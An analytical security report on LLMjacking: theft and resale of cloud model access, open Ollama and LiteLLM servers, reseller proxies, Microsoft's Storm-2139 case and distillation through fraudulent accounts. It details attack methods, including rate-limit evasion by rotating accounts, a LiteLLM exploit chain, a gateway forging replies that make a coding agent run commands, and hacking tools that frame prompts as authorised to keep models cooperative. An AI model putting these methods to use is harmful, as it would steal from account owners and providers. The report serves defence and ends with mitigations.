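The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after finding intruders who stole cloud credentials, checked which hosted models they could reach and used them at the account owner's expense. It estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day with Anthropic's Claude 2. That September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. Both figures are calculations of what heavy use could cost, not actual bills.

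Sysdig observed much more uneven use. On most days intruders sent a few hundred requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, but they sent 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024 and another 15,000 on 24 July. Those two bursts made up about 89% of the 85,000 requests that Sysdig detected, so the tenfold increase it reported in July is probably weak evidence of steady growth.

Sysdig could read many of the prompts because some intruders never checked whether the victim was recording them. About 95% were role-play, much of it sexual. One user was apparently a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a degree project on chatbots. Amazon and other firms had restricted their services in Russia, so Sysdig thinks the student reached the model through a bot outside the country. More careful intruders avoided accounts that recorded prompts, or switched the recording off, but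 Amazon's separate log of account activity still showed which models they had called.

### From a leaked key to a paying customer

By 2026 the reported attacks had developed into a recognisable sequence, although not every intruder goes through all of it:

1. The intruder obtains a credential, such as an API key, a key for a service account (an identity that belongs to a program, not a person) or a session token from a login that has already taken place.
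2. They send a tiny request to see whether it works.
3. If its permissions are too narrow, they look for other credentials or create new ones.
4. They switch on any model services that the victim has not been using.
5. They load the credential into a proxy, a server that passes requests from paying customers to the model provider.
6. The customers' requests arrive in bulk until the provider limits them or somebody revokes the credential.

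Some intruders obtain their first credential by searching public code for keys that developers have published by mistake. Others use malware that reads the settings files of AI tools on a developer's computer. ITmedia reports that these files often contain paid API keys in plain text. Unit 42 also blames malicious npm packages that steal credentials from a developer's machine and then infect the software the developer publishes. It fears that the credentials already stolen this way could supply resellers for years.

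Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a group that collected API keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. An owner who watches only for high spending will therefore miss the theft until bulk requests start.

A company can also become a victim without using hosted models. In several incidents that Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, investigated in 2026, intruders used stolen access keys to turn on AI services that had been off. Sysdig had warned two years earlier that having to activate a model was no protection, because an intruder could activate it.

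### Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes an intrusion from May 2026 that included most of these steps. The intruder started with a long-term access key for a cloud identity. They looked up the account's details, then used a test mode that checks whether a command would be allowed, without running it. Their first attempts to call a model failed, in at least one case because the account's owner had never completed a form explaining what they would use the models for.

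The intruder then used the key to create a temporary session, named it to look like an ordinary login, and attached an administrator policy. CrowdStrike thinks the intruder used the session to log in to the cloud's web console and submit the missing form.

Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes the intruder's use of temporary credentials as gaining elevated permissions. But according to CrowdStrike, those credentials had the same permissions as the stolen identity. They gave the intruder a convenient way to log in, and the original key must already have had permission to enable the models. Limiting the key to the permissions its owner needed for work might have stopped the attack at the form for enabling the models.

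After the models were enabled, the intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. The cloud service then throttled the account, and only a few more requests got through.

CrowdStrike infers from the traffic that the intruder was serving customers. Most requests varied widely in length and went to many models in many regions, as requests from many people would. The intruder also sent requests of one or a few tokens, mainly to one large model in one region, probably to check that the service still worked.

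The report gives no final bill, as Shivam points out, so nobody outside the investigation knows what this cost. The number of requests is a poor guide to the cost, because some produced error messages instead of answers.

### An AI system in someone else's cloud

Some intruders want more than model access they can resell. On 8 September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group published a case in which an intruder built an entire AI system inside a victim's cloud. According to ITmedia, a developer had accidentally exposed a GitHub access token, which the intruder used to get into the company's Google Cloud environment.

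The intruder enabled Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, and started high-performance machines. They then installed LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards model requests to one or more providers, and Manus, an AI agent. They changed the firewall so they could reach the system from outside. They also created a service account with editing rights and exported its key, so revoking the GitHub token would no longer have been enough to remove them.

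Next they searched the company's data warehouse for tables containing more API keys and credentials. They set up a system that retrieved the company's documents and gave them to a model to answer questions. Finally, they requested a larger quota of Nvidia graphics cards and kept several large machines running at the company's expense.

The bill may have been the smaller part of the damage in this case, because the intruder could use the company's own computing power to search its data.

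An intruder can use the same resources against other companies. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign from the same Google report. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud and assembled AI agents that scanned for and collected credentials. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, changing their network addresses and fixing faults without an operator.

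John Hultquist, the threat intelligence group's chief analyst, told the *Financial Times* that a Chinese espionage group was involved in one case where intruders ran their own models on a victim's cloud servers, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026).

### Fresh accounts to escape the limits

On 2 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant published a report on more of these incidents. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the report put the cost at over $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and at up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off the intruders.

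A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 used a misconfigured service account key to get into one cloud environment and reach an AI service. It then tried to create more API keys and enable more services in victims' projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

UNC6993 also ran a fake website for people who wanted to join a group of language-model users. The site tricked visitors into pasting data that contained an active access token. Such a token lets a thief skip the password and the second login check, because the real user has already passed both.

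Another intruder signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements, chose the most expensive models and sent large volumes of requests. To get round the provider's rate limits, which cap how many requests can be sent in a given time, the intruder repeatedly created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, a tactic Google calls "burn and rotate". A limit on each account does little against someone who can create accounts freely. The intruder also watched the provider's billing page to track the victim's costs.

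One intruder also kept access by disguising a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills. Another widened their access by exploiting a flaw in a victim's LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Revoking only the key used in the suspicious requests may therefore leave the intruder with another way in.

### How a reseller hides the keys

The people who sell stolen access are often different from those who broke in. Google calls the sellers "LLM Mixers", while Unit 42 uses "transfer stations" for a wider grey market that includes them. Both describe businesses that combine many credentials behind one proxy.

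A customer pays the reseller and receives a key that works only on the reseller's proxy. For each request, the proxy replaces this key with a stolen credential, forwards the request to the provider, returns the answer and deducts the cost from the customer's balance. The customer never sees the stolen credential, and the provider sees the proxy's network address instead of the customer's. If an owner revokes one credential, the proxy can switch to another, and the customer may not notice.

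Resellers can do this with free software. Unit 42 found that many transfer stations use one of a few open-source programs, such as new-api and one-api. An older family of proxies descends from a program published in April 2023. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reports that newer versions of these proxies added passwords, stopped recording prompts and hid the server's real address behind temporary web addresses.

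Sysdig found one of these proxies with 55 keys for DeepSeek's models, as well as keys for other services. Spreading requests across many keys keeps each owner's bill low enough to avoid suspicion. Split equally among 55 owners, $100,000 of use would cost each about $1,800. The enormous bills of 2026 suggest that some resellers now prefer to use a key as heavily as they can before its owner notices.

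In one of Google's cases, the intruder registered a web address that looked like it belonged to one of the victim's internal machines. The intruder used it to route the company's AI access to newapi.pro, a resale business whose customers then used up the company's quota. Another intruder offered access to several companies' models under a single invented brand, D1337-KAIROS.

Resellers advertise openly on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Many of their customers are developers looking for a cheaper service, and others live in countries where the original service is unavailable. Unit 42 warns that a reseller can send buyers' prompts to an inferior model, a substitution that the checks in the previous section try to detect, and can search buyers' conversations for secrets to use in later attacks.

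According to LB.ua, Google's researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut the cost of a $200 monthly plan to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. Such discounts may be getting rarer, since ITmedia reports that the average price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026.

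### What Jet Night's figures imply

Google's most detailed figures concern a reseller called Jet Night. Someone who supplied it with stolen API keys made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours, leaving the keys' owner with a bill of nearly $1 million.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | $1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 | About $2 |
| Calls per second | 500,000 ÷ (8 × 3,600) | At least 17 |
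| Cost per hour | $1,000,000 ÷ 8 | About $125,000 |

At that rate, a bill would reach $100,000 in 48 minutes. None of the Google findings that TechRadar quotes supports its claim that costs can reach six figures in six minutes.

Two dollars is a lot for one call. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each call would have used about 200,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels. The customers may have been running coding agents, which can send large parts of a program with every request.

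Other resellers' traffic appears to cost far less per call. Unit 42 writes that transfer stations can make tens of millions of calls a day and cause hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges, which works out at less than ten cents per call. An owner who sets an alarm only on the number of requests could therefore miss a few very expensive ones.

Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250, so Jet Night is 40% to 76% cheaper. Google concludes that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys.

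The price gap alone does not prove this, because a reseller could buy one $200 subscription and share it among several customers. But a reseller that paid for API calls at the rate in this incident would use up a customer's $60 after 30 calls. The stolen keys that Google traced to Jet Night are stronger evidence. The service has also announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google thinks these probably happened when victims revoked their keys.

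The victim's loss was probably much larger than the thieves' income. Jet Night would need to sell almost 16,700 months of access at $60 each to earn $1 million. A reseller that pays little or nothing for tokens has no reason to discourage customers from wasting them.

### Why mining cryptocurrency costs the victim less

Before LLMjacking, criminals often used stolen cloud access to mine cryptocurrency on the victim's machines, which is called cryptojacking. The main difference for the victim is that LLMjacking can run up charges faster.

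A miner has to start machines and keep them running, and the cloud provider charges for each one by the hour. If a machine with one graphics card costs $4 an hour, a miner would need more than 31,000 of them to match Jet Night's $125,000 an hour, far beyond an ordinary customer's quota. Someone stealing model access uses machines the provider is already running. They can send thousands of requests at once, choose the most expensive model and fill each request with text, and the provider charges for every token.

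Billing practices make credential theft more damaging. Unit 42 explains that many providers set no limit on an account's tokens because legitimate needs are hard to predict and a limit could interrupt work. They send a bill at the end of the period, by which time a thief may have used an enormous number of tokens.

Even an account owner who reacts quickly may lose a lot of money. Dark Reading describes a man whose Amazon cloud bill was normally about $2 a month. One morning he found it had reached $730 in two or three hours. He had switched on cost alerts, which Amazon leaves off by default, and closed the account almost immediately. But the charges took time to appear, and the total for about half a day came to between $10,000 and $20,000.

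The loss is roughly the hourly cost multiplied by the time between the first bulk request and the moment the access stops. At Jet Night's rate, a four-hour delay in the alert would cost the victim half a million dollars.

Amazon eventually covered the man's bill, but Unit 42 writes that organisations have very little chance of recovering the money and that the charges could bankrupt a small business. Neither account shows how often providers forgive these debts.

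Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking because resale brings in money quickly. The incentives support this forecast, since an intruder can sell a stolen key as soon as it works and does not have to install mining software that the victim's security tools might recognise.

### Who publishes the numbers

Nearly all these figures come from companies that benefit when customers worry about LLMjacking. Sysdig, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sell security products, and Unit 42's article on stolen tokens includes a long list of Palo Alto Networks products. Google sells security services as well as the cloud and model services that the thieves abuse.

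The cases may still be true, since companies that respond to incidents can see logs and bills that outsiders cannot, and the attacks they describe have many details in common. But these companies tend to publish the most dramatic cases, and victims who lost a few hundred dollars are unlikely to have hired Mandiant. Google's "up to $1 million" is a maximum, and its report gives no typical loss.

The cases may also overlap. Unit 42 responded to thefts in which a reseller was using exposed credentials within minutes and the charges reached nearly $1 million. Neither Unit 42 nor Google names its victims, so one of these thefts could be an incident that Google also describes.

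There seems to be no independent count of victims. Mandiant refers only to "several" incidents in 2026. CrowdStrike reports that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the AI-related techniques it observed in the year to June 2026, but this figure doesn't measure how many companies were attacked.

CrowdStrike also puts LLMjacking under "cost harvesting", a category for attackers who deliberately run up a victim's bill to cause financial harm. This category fits the evidence badly, because resellers want usable model access and a large bill makes them more likely to lose it.

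Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (17 November 2026) reports that a botnet, a network of machines under one attacker's control, used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. The case shows that this kind of theft can be large, but not how many companies it affects.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

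The best-documented attempt to break up a resale network is a civil lawsuit by Microsoft. The company discovered in July 2024 that outsiders were abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, according to teiss, and in December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into three groups. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and sold access at different prices, and users made images with them, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter the accounts, and resold access with instructions for bypassing the safeguards.

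Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen API keys and a proxy program to generate thousands of harmful images on Microsoft's service. It also alleges that one defendant had a version of the proxy for Google's cloud and what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Microsoft based its claims on laws against computer intrusion, organised crime and the circumvention of copyright protection, among others.

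Three of the seven users described in the complaint do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so a filter that checks only for harmful content would not have detected them.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. When the case became public in January 2025, members speculated about one another's identities on a forum, and some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. In one email, an anonymous sender who may have been a competitor claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users.

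In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

Microsoft credits the lawsuit with cutting off the network's income and deterring its members. The seizure and the quarrels support its claim of disruption, but Microsoft gives no figures for the network's income or traffic before and after. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's later list of its actions against cybercrime, mentions arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another, but neither for Storm-2139. The resellers that Google found in 2026 show that the suit also left the wider trade intact.

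## Closing model servers and gateways left open to the internet

Strangers can use an organisation's model without stealing a key if the organisation runs it on a machine that accepts requests from the internet and doesn't require a login.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented insurer, moves its claims model to a rented cloud machine and serves it with Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. An ordinary installation of Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine, at the address 127.0.0.1. The usual Docker set-up, which many people choose instead, accepts them on every network connection the machine has. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that tutorials often recommend the same setting so that a colleague's laptop can connect. Ollama has no login of its own, so if the machine has a public address and no firewall, anyone can use the model.

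Exposed servers are often test systems that developers gave public addresses and then forgot about. An open gateway is worse than an open model server because it may hold keys for a dozen providers, which would let a stranger run up bills for commercial models too.

### How many servers are open

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning for their joint study, *Silent Brothers*. The Hacker News (2026) and many others reported the figure in January 2026 as about 175,000 servers.

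The figure in Elestio's *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Wide Open Right Now* is a running total, not the number open at any one time. The scans behind it saw 36% of the hosts only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. One server can also appear several times in such a total if its address changes. Xu and colleagues scanned the public internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026. By that measure, Elestio's title overstates the problem roughly tenfold. However, the daily count rose by 53% over the year, so the problem is still growing.

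SentinelLABS also found that over 48% of the hosts advertised tool-calling, which means only that their models can write tool requests. It describes these hosts as able to execute code and use other systems, which probably goes too far, because when a stranger calls a model, the stranger's own program would have to carry out the requests. Some hosts seemed to be set up to search their owners' documents, but the study doesn't establish how many would let a stranger reach private files or run commands.

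### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Resellers look for these servers. In December 2025 Pillar Security put decoys online that resembled badly configured AI systems, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about 40 days. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a business with three stages:

1. Bots scan the internet for open model servers, and public search engines such as Shodan and Censys list many of them.
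2. Between two and eight hours after a scan, on average, machines linked to a site called silver.inc test what it found. They try placeholder keys, list the models and judge the quality of the answers.
3. The site sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%, advertising on Discord and Telegram.

The 35,000 sessions also include traffic from a separate campaign to find servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. By late January, this campaign accounted for 60% of the traffic. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between it and this business.

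Session counts are also a poor guide to the number of attackers. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that four Ollama decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days. Most were automated attempts to find servers and list their models, and one address sent 63,690 of them.

Pillar's evidence is stronger for the scanning and testing of open servers than for the sale of access to them. An open Ollama server mostly offers open-weight models, so silver.inc must have obtained its commercial models some other way, such as through open gateways or stolen keys. Cohen and Fogel do not describe buying access from the site and seeing the request arrive at one of their decoys, which would have linked the testing to the sales.

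They have identified the seller only by an alias, although they claim "complete attribution". The site's administration page displays "Hiii I'm Hecker", and the site shares some technical settings with another service, nexeonai.com. This is decent evidence that the same people run both sites, but it comes from one company that sells protection against such attacks.

### A hacking tool that borrowed its reasoning

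Other intruders use the model themselves. On 12 June 2026 someone connected an automated hacking tool to an open Ollama server that Sysdig could monitor. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Clark could reconstruct how it worked (*LLMjacking evolved*, 2026).

The tool prompted the model to identify the software on a target, match it to known flaws, write an attack, search captured files for passwords and choose the next command. In one version the model could only propose attacks, and ordinary code checked whether they had worked. The operator added stages and rewrote instructions during the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours. Two days later, the operator returned with the improved tool.

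Clark introduces it as a tool that tries to break into a victim's systems, but the targets he saw were all on private networks. They included two made-up applications the operator had set up for practice and, on 14 June, a range of addresses used by the training site HackTheBox. Clark acknowledges that the tool could have a legitimate purpose. The instructions described the work as authorised, but he thinks this was meant to keep the model cooperative. The operator had no permission to use the server in any case.

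A similar case did involve a real target. *Proof Over Prediction*, from the security firm Zenity, describes someone who used a hijacked server to run Strix, an AI agent that tests websites for weaknesses, against a live French online shop. The agent had instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Between March and May 2026, the firm's research group, Zenity Labs, caught three operators using its decoys to power hacking tools.

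The owner of an open server may not notice unauthorised use from the bill, because a rented machine usually costs the same however many requests it handles. The main signs are slow answers and a busy graphics card.

### One gateway, many keys

LiteLLM, the gateway that appeared in several of the intrusions in the previous section, lets a company store its provider keys in one place. Each employee or application gets a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains how someone with an ordinary virtual key could take over the whole server by combining three publicly catalogued flaws (CVEs).

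| Flaw | What LiteLLM failed to control | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47101 | The list of functions a user could request for a new key | Access to functions reserved for administrators |
| CVE-2026-47102 | The fields users could change in their own account record | The administrator role |
| CVE-2026-40217 | What an uploaded program could do | The ability to run commands on the server |

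The first flaw was in how LiteLLM handled the list of allowed functions that users could attach to a key. The list should only have narrowed what the key could do, but LiteLLM also allowed any function on it that the user's role did not permit. An ordinary user could therefore create a more powerful key than their own and use it to become an administrator through the second flaw.

Reports often mention CVE-2026-40217, but exploiting it normally requires an administrator's credential. The flaw is in a LiteLLM feature for testing small programs that filter the gateway's traffic. LiteLLM tried to make these programs safe by rejecting forbidden words, but attackers could get round that by assembling the words while the program ran. In the default Docker image, an attacker's commands would run with full control of the container.

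Attackers began trying this flaw on the day of the fix. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to its decoys between 15 April and 24 May 2026. The attackers tried 47 likely administrator keys, including the example key in LiteLLM's documentation. Of the requests, 520 only checked whether the key worked and the feature would run code. Real attacks followed in May. Zenity Labs repeated two of them on a vulnerable copy in its laboratory, and both worked, one exposing a planted secret and the other running a command. The report does not establish that any particular company lost its keys this way.

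An intruder who controls a gateway can read the provider keys and conversations and change the model's answers. Obsidian Security demonstrated a changed answer with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected through a compromised LiteLLM server. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with a forged command and altered the information used by an automatic safety check. Claude Code then ran the command on the developer's computer. The model's weights were intact, so none of the weight checks described earlier would have revealed the attack. Customers of LLM Mixers take the same risk, because the reseller's proxy handles every answer.

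### When strangers can change the model

On an open Ollama server, weight tampering and LLMjacking need the same access. The address that accepts questions for a model also accepts commands to download, create, copy and delete models. A stranger who found Larkfield's server could delete its claims model and create another with the same name. The new model could have different weights, or the same weights with a hidden instruction to recommend payment. As in the earlier Azure example, Larkfield's application would keep calling the model by that name.

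Intruders have run their own models on a victim's cloud servers, as Google's chief analyst described in the espionage case mentioned earlier. The evidence for open Ollama servers comes mostly from decoys. Elzer and colleagues recorded misuse of the functions that manage models, but their decoys only imitated Ollama and had no real model for an attacker to replace.

Some attackers use Ollama's download function to make a server contact a web address they choose, possibly inside the owner's private network. They do this by giving the address in place of a model's name. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, and Zenity Labs in *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* both saw attackers testing this on decoy servers in 2026. A download request in a server's log may therefore not be an attempt to install a model.

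An attacker could silently replace the owner's model, though no such incident has been published so far. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, reports a test on the writer's own server which confirmed that Ollama accepts changes without a login. A reseller has little reason to replace the model, because a damaged one might alert the owner. But someone who has left a server open is probably not watching it closely, so a careful replacement could go unnoticed.

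### Six fixes, in order

The measures below start with those that keep out the most unauthorised users for the least work. They are mostly standard security advice, and no trial has measured how many of these attacks each one stops, but an owner can test whether each is in place.

| Fix | Test | What the owner should see |
|---|---|---|
| Find every server | Scan the organisation's public addresses, including the usual ports for Ollama (11434) and LiteLLM (4000), and check the results against its list of cloud machines | No server that the list omits |
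| Bind it to a private network | Request the list of models from an outside connection, such as a phone | No reply |
| Require a login | From inside the network, try no key, a wrong key and the software's example key | Three refusals |
| Separate running models from changing them | With the application's key, ask to delete a model that does not exist | A refusal, not a "model not found" message |
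| Patch | Ask the running server for its version and compare it with current security advisories | A version that includes every fix |
| Keep provider keys out of the gateway | List every secret that the gateway's account can read | No long-lived provider key |

A port scan can miss a server on an unusual port, so the owner should also check cloud bills and ask the teams that rent machines. The outside test matters even if the firewall looks correct, because Docker can bypass the machine's own firewall rules when it opens a port.

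Ollama needs separate software in front of it to check logins. The same software can let the application send prompts while reserving the download, create, copy and delete functions for an administrator. The deletion test is harmless because it uses the name of a model that does not exist. A "model not found" reply means the request reached Ollama, which would have deleted a real model.

Few owners patch open servers. Xu and colleagues tracked five flaws and found that only 0.43–2.90% of the vulnerable addresses later showed a repaired version. Release notes can contribute to this when they don't identify security fixes. According to NewMaxx (2026), in February 2026 Ollama fixed a flaw that let strangers read API keys and conversations from a server's memory, but the notes did not mark the release as a security update.

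Anyone running LiteLLM also has to keep up with its security fixes. Version 1.83.14 was the first to fix all three flaws in Obsidian Security's chain, but OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, lists another that the developers fixed only in 1.84.0. Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208* describes an earlier flaw that let someone without a key read the gateway's database. Updating does not remove an intruder who is already in. Obsidian Security recommends reviewing administrator accounts and any code that runs on each request, including code that the administration page does not show, and replacing the stored keys if they may have leaked.

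The last fix is often only partly possible, because a gateway needs some way to call the providers. On a cloud service, the gateway can often use a short-lived identity token instead of a stored key. An intruder could still use the token while controlling the gateway, but a stolen copy would soon expire. If a provider accepts only stored keys, the owner can restrict each key to calling models and set a spending limit.

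Models on a server that was open to the internet may have been changed before it was closed. Ollama lists a hash for each installed model, which the owner can compare with one recorded before the exposure. Without an earlier record, the safest course is to rebuild the machine and reinstall the models from a verified copy.

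## Access through false accounts, and copying a model from its answers

People can also misuse a hosted model without taking anything from its customers, by opening accounts under false names or using a model that the provider has barred them from. The provider is then the victim, even if someone pays the bill.

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who get round this restriction with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed different customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the resellers use false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen customer keys.

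An account is therefore a poor guide to who is using it. Anthropic investigated an account with a randomly generated email address and found that more than a dozen unrelated customers were using it. One customer had used Claude to draft a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus.

### Outsiders and Claude Mythos Preview

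In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to about 40 companies to help them improve their security before a wider release. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's explanation that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access, and that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor.

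Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have got in.

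If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's login worked on a model the contractor was not supposed to use. Giving each person access only to specific models would have stopped the group even after they guessed the address.

### How distillation works

Many false accounts exist to collect training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Someone copying a competitor's model goes through much the same steps:

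1. They choose questions that exercise the skill they want, such as repairing faulty code. Some use their own customers' requests.
2. They send the questions to the teacher, often through thousands of accounts, and save the answers.
3. They throw out poor answers, often with a language model as the judge.
4. They train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

Some also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

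In the fourth step, the student's average loss on the teacher's text is lowest when the two models' probabilities match, so lowering the loss moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, even though the copier sees only text. For example, if the teacher answers a question "yes" 80% of the time, a student that says "yes" half the time has an average loss of 0.69, and one that says it 80% of the time has a loss of 0.50.

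A copied model is best at the subjects its training questions covered and learns little about others. If it is much smaller than the original, it may not be able to reproduce the original's harder reasoning. But general reasoning skill can carry over to subjects the questions didn't cover. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that in its own research a copied model gained dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the answers it was trained on hardly mentioned those subjects, and that the original's safeguards did not carry over.

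Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model and can run it immediately. Someone who distils the model from its answers gets an imitation, and needs their own model and processors to train it. But a distiller does not have to smuggle anything out, because the answers are what the provider sells, so limits on outgoing traffic would not help. At an illustrative 1,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges in the largest campaign below would come to about 600 gigabytes of text, over four times the size of a 70-billion-weight checkpoint. The provider does get a record of every request, while a weight thief might leave no such record.

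### The campaigns that Google and Anthropic report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. The senders tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's language, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time. It attributes such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any.

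By September, Google was reporting regular campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts across text, images, audio and video, according to SecurityBrief US. The February figure, a thousand times smaller, describes a single case, so comparing the two does not measure growth.

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column gives each as a daily average.

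| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of these exchanges had purposes other than generating new training examples for a student model. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot's customers believed they were using its Kimi model. This is the substitution problem from the section on hosted models, except that the hidden model may have been better than the advertised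 one. Forwarding the requests also exposed the customers' data, which in DeepSeek's case included working credentials for a Russian government database.

A company can also get training data without sending any requests. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax ran its own resale service through a shell company.

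### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic based its February accusations on internet addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in step. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

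This is stronger evidence than a guess from internet addresses alone, but Anthropic describes the records without publishing them, so outsiders cannot check the match. The US government has given the claim some support. On 8 September the NSA, FBI and CISA named six firms in a joint advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Five are also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth is StepFun. The agencies did not name Xiaomi or SenseTime, which Anthropic did. Their findings may not be fully independent of Anthropic's, since the company shares what it knows with the authorities.

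The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the allegations or to requests for comment. Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters in October. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US claims as "groundless and legally unsound".

It is much less certain how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Establishing that claim would require comparing student models trained with and without Claude's answers, not just counting exchanges. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes such a comparison for these companies' models.

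### Identity checks and limits across accounts

When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an excluded country, it can require the account's owner to prove their identity, and it bans those who do not. This makes each false account harder to keep, but Anthropic has published no figures on how many distillers the check stops. The check cannot stop someone who uses a real customer's stolen key or buys existing transcripts.

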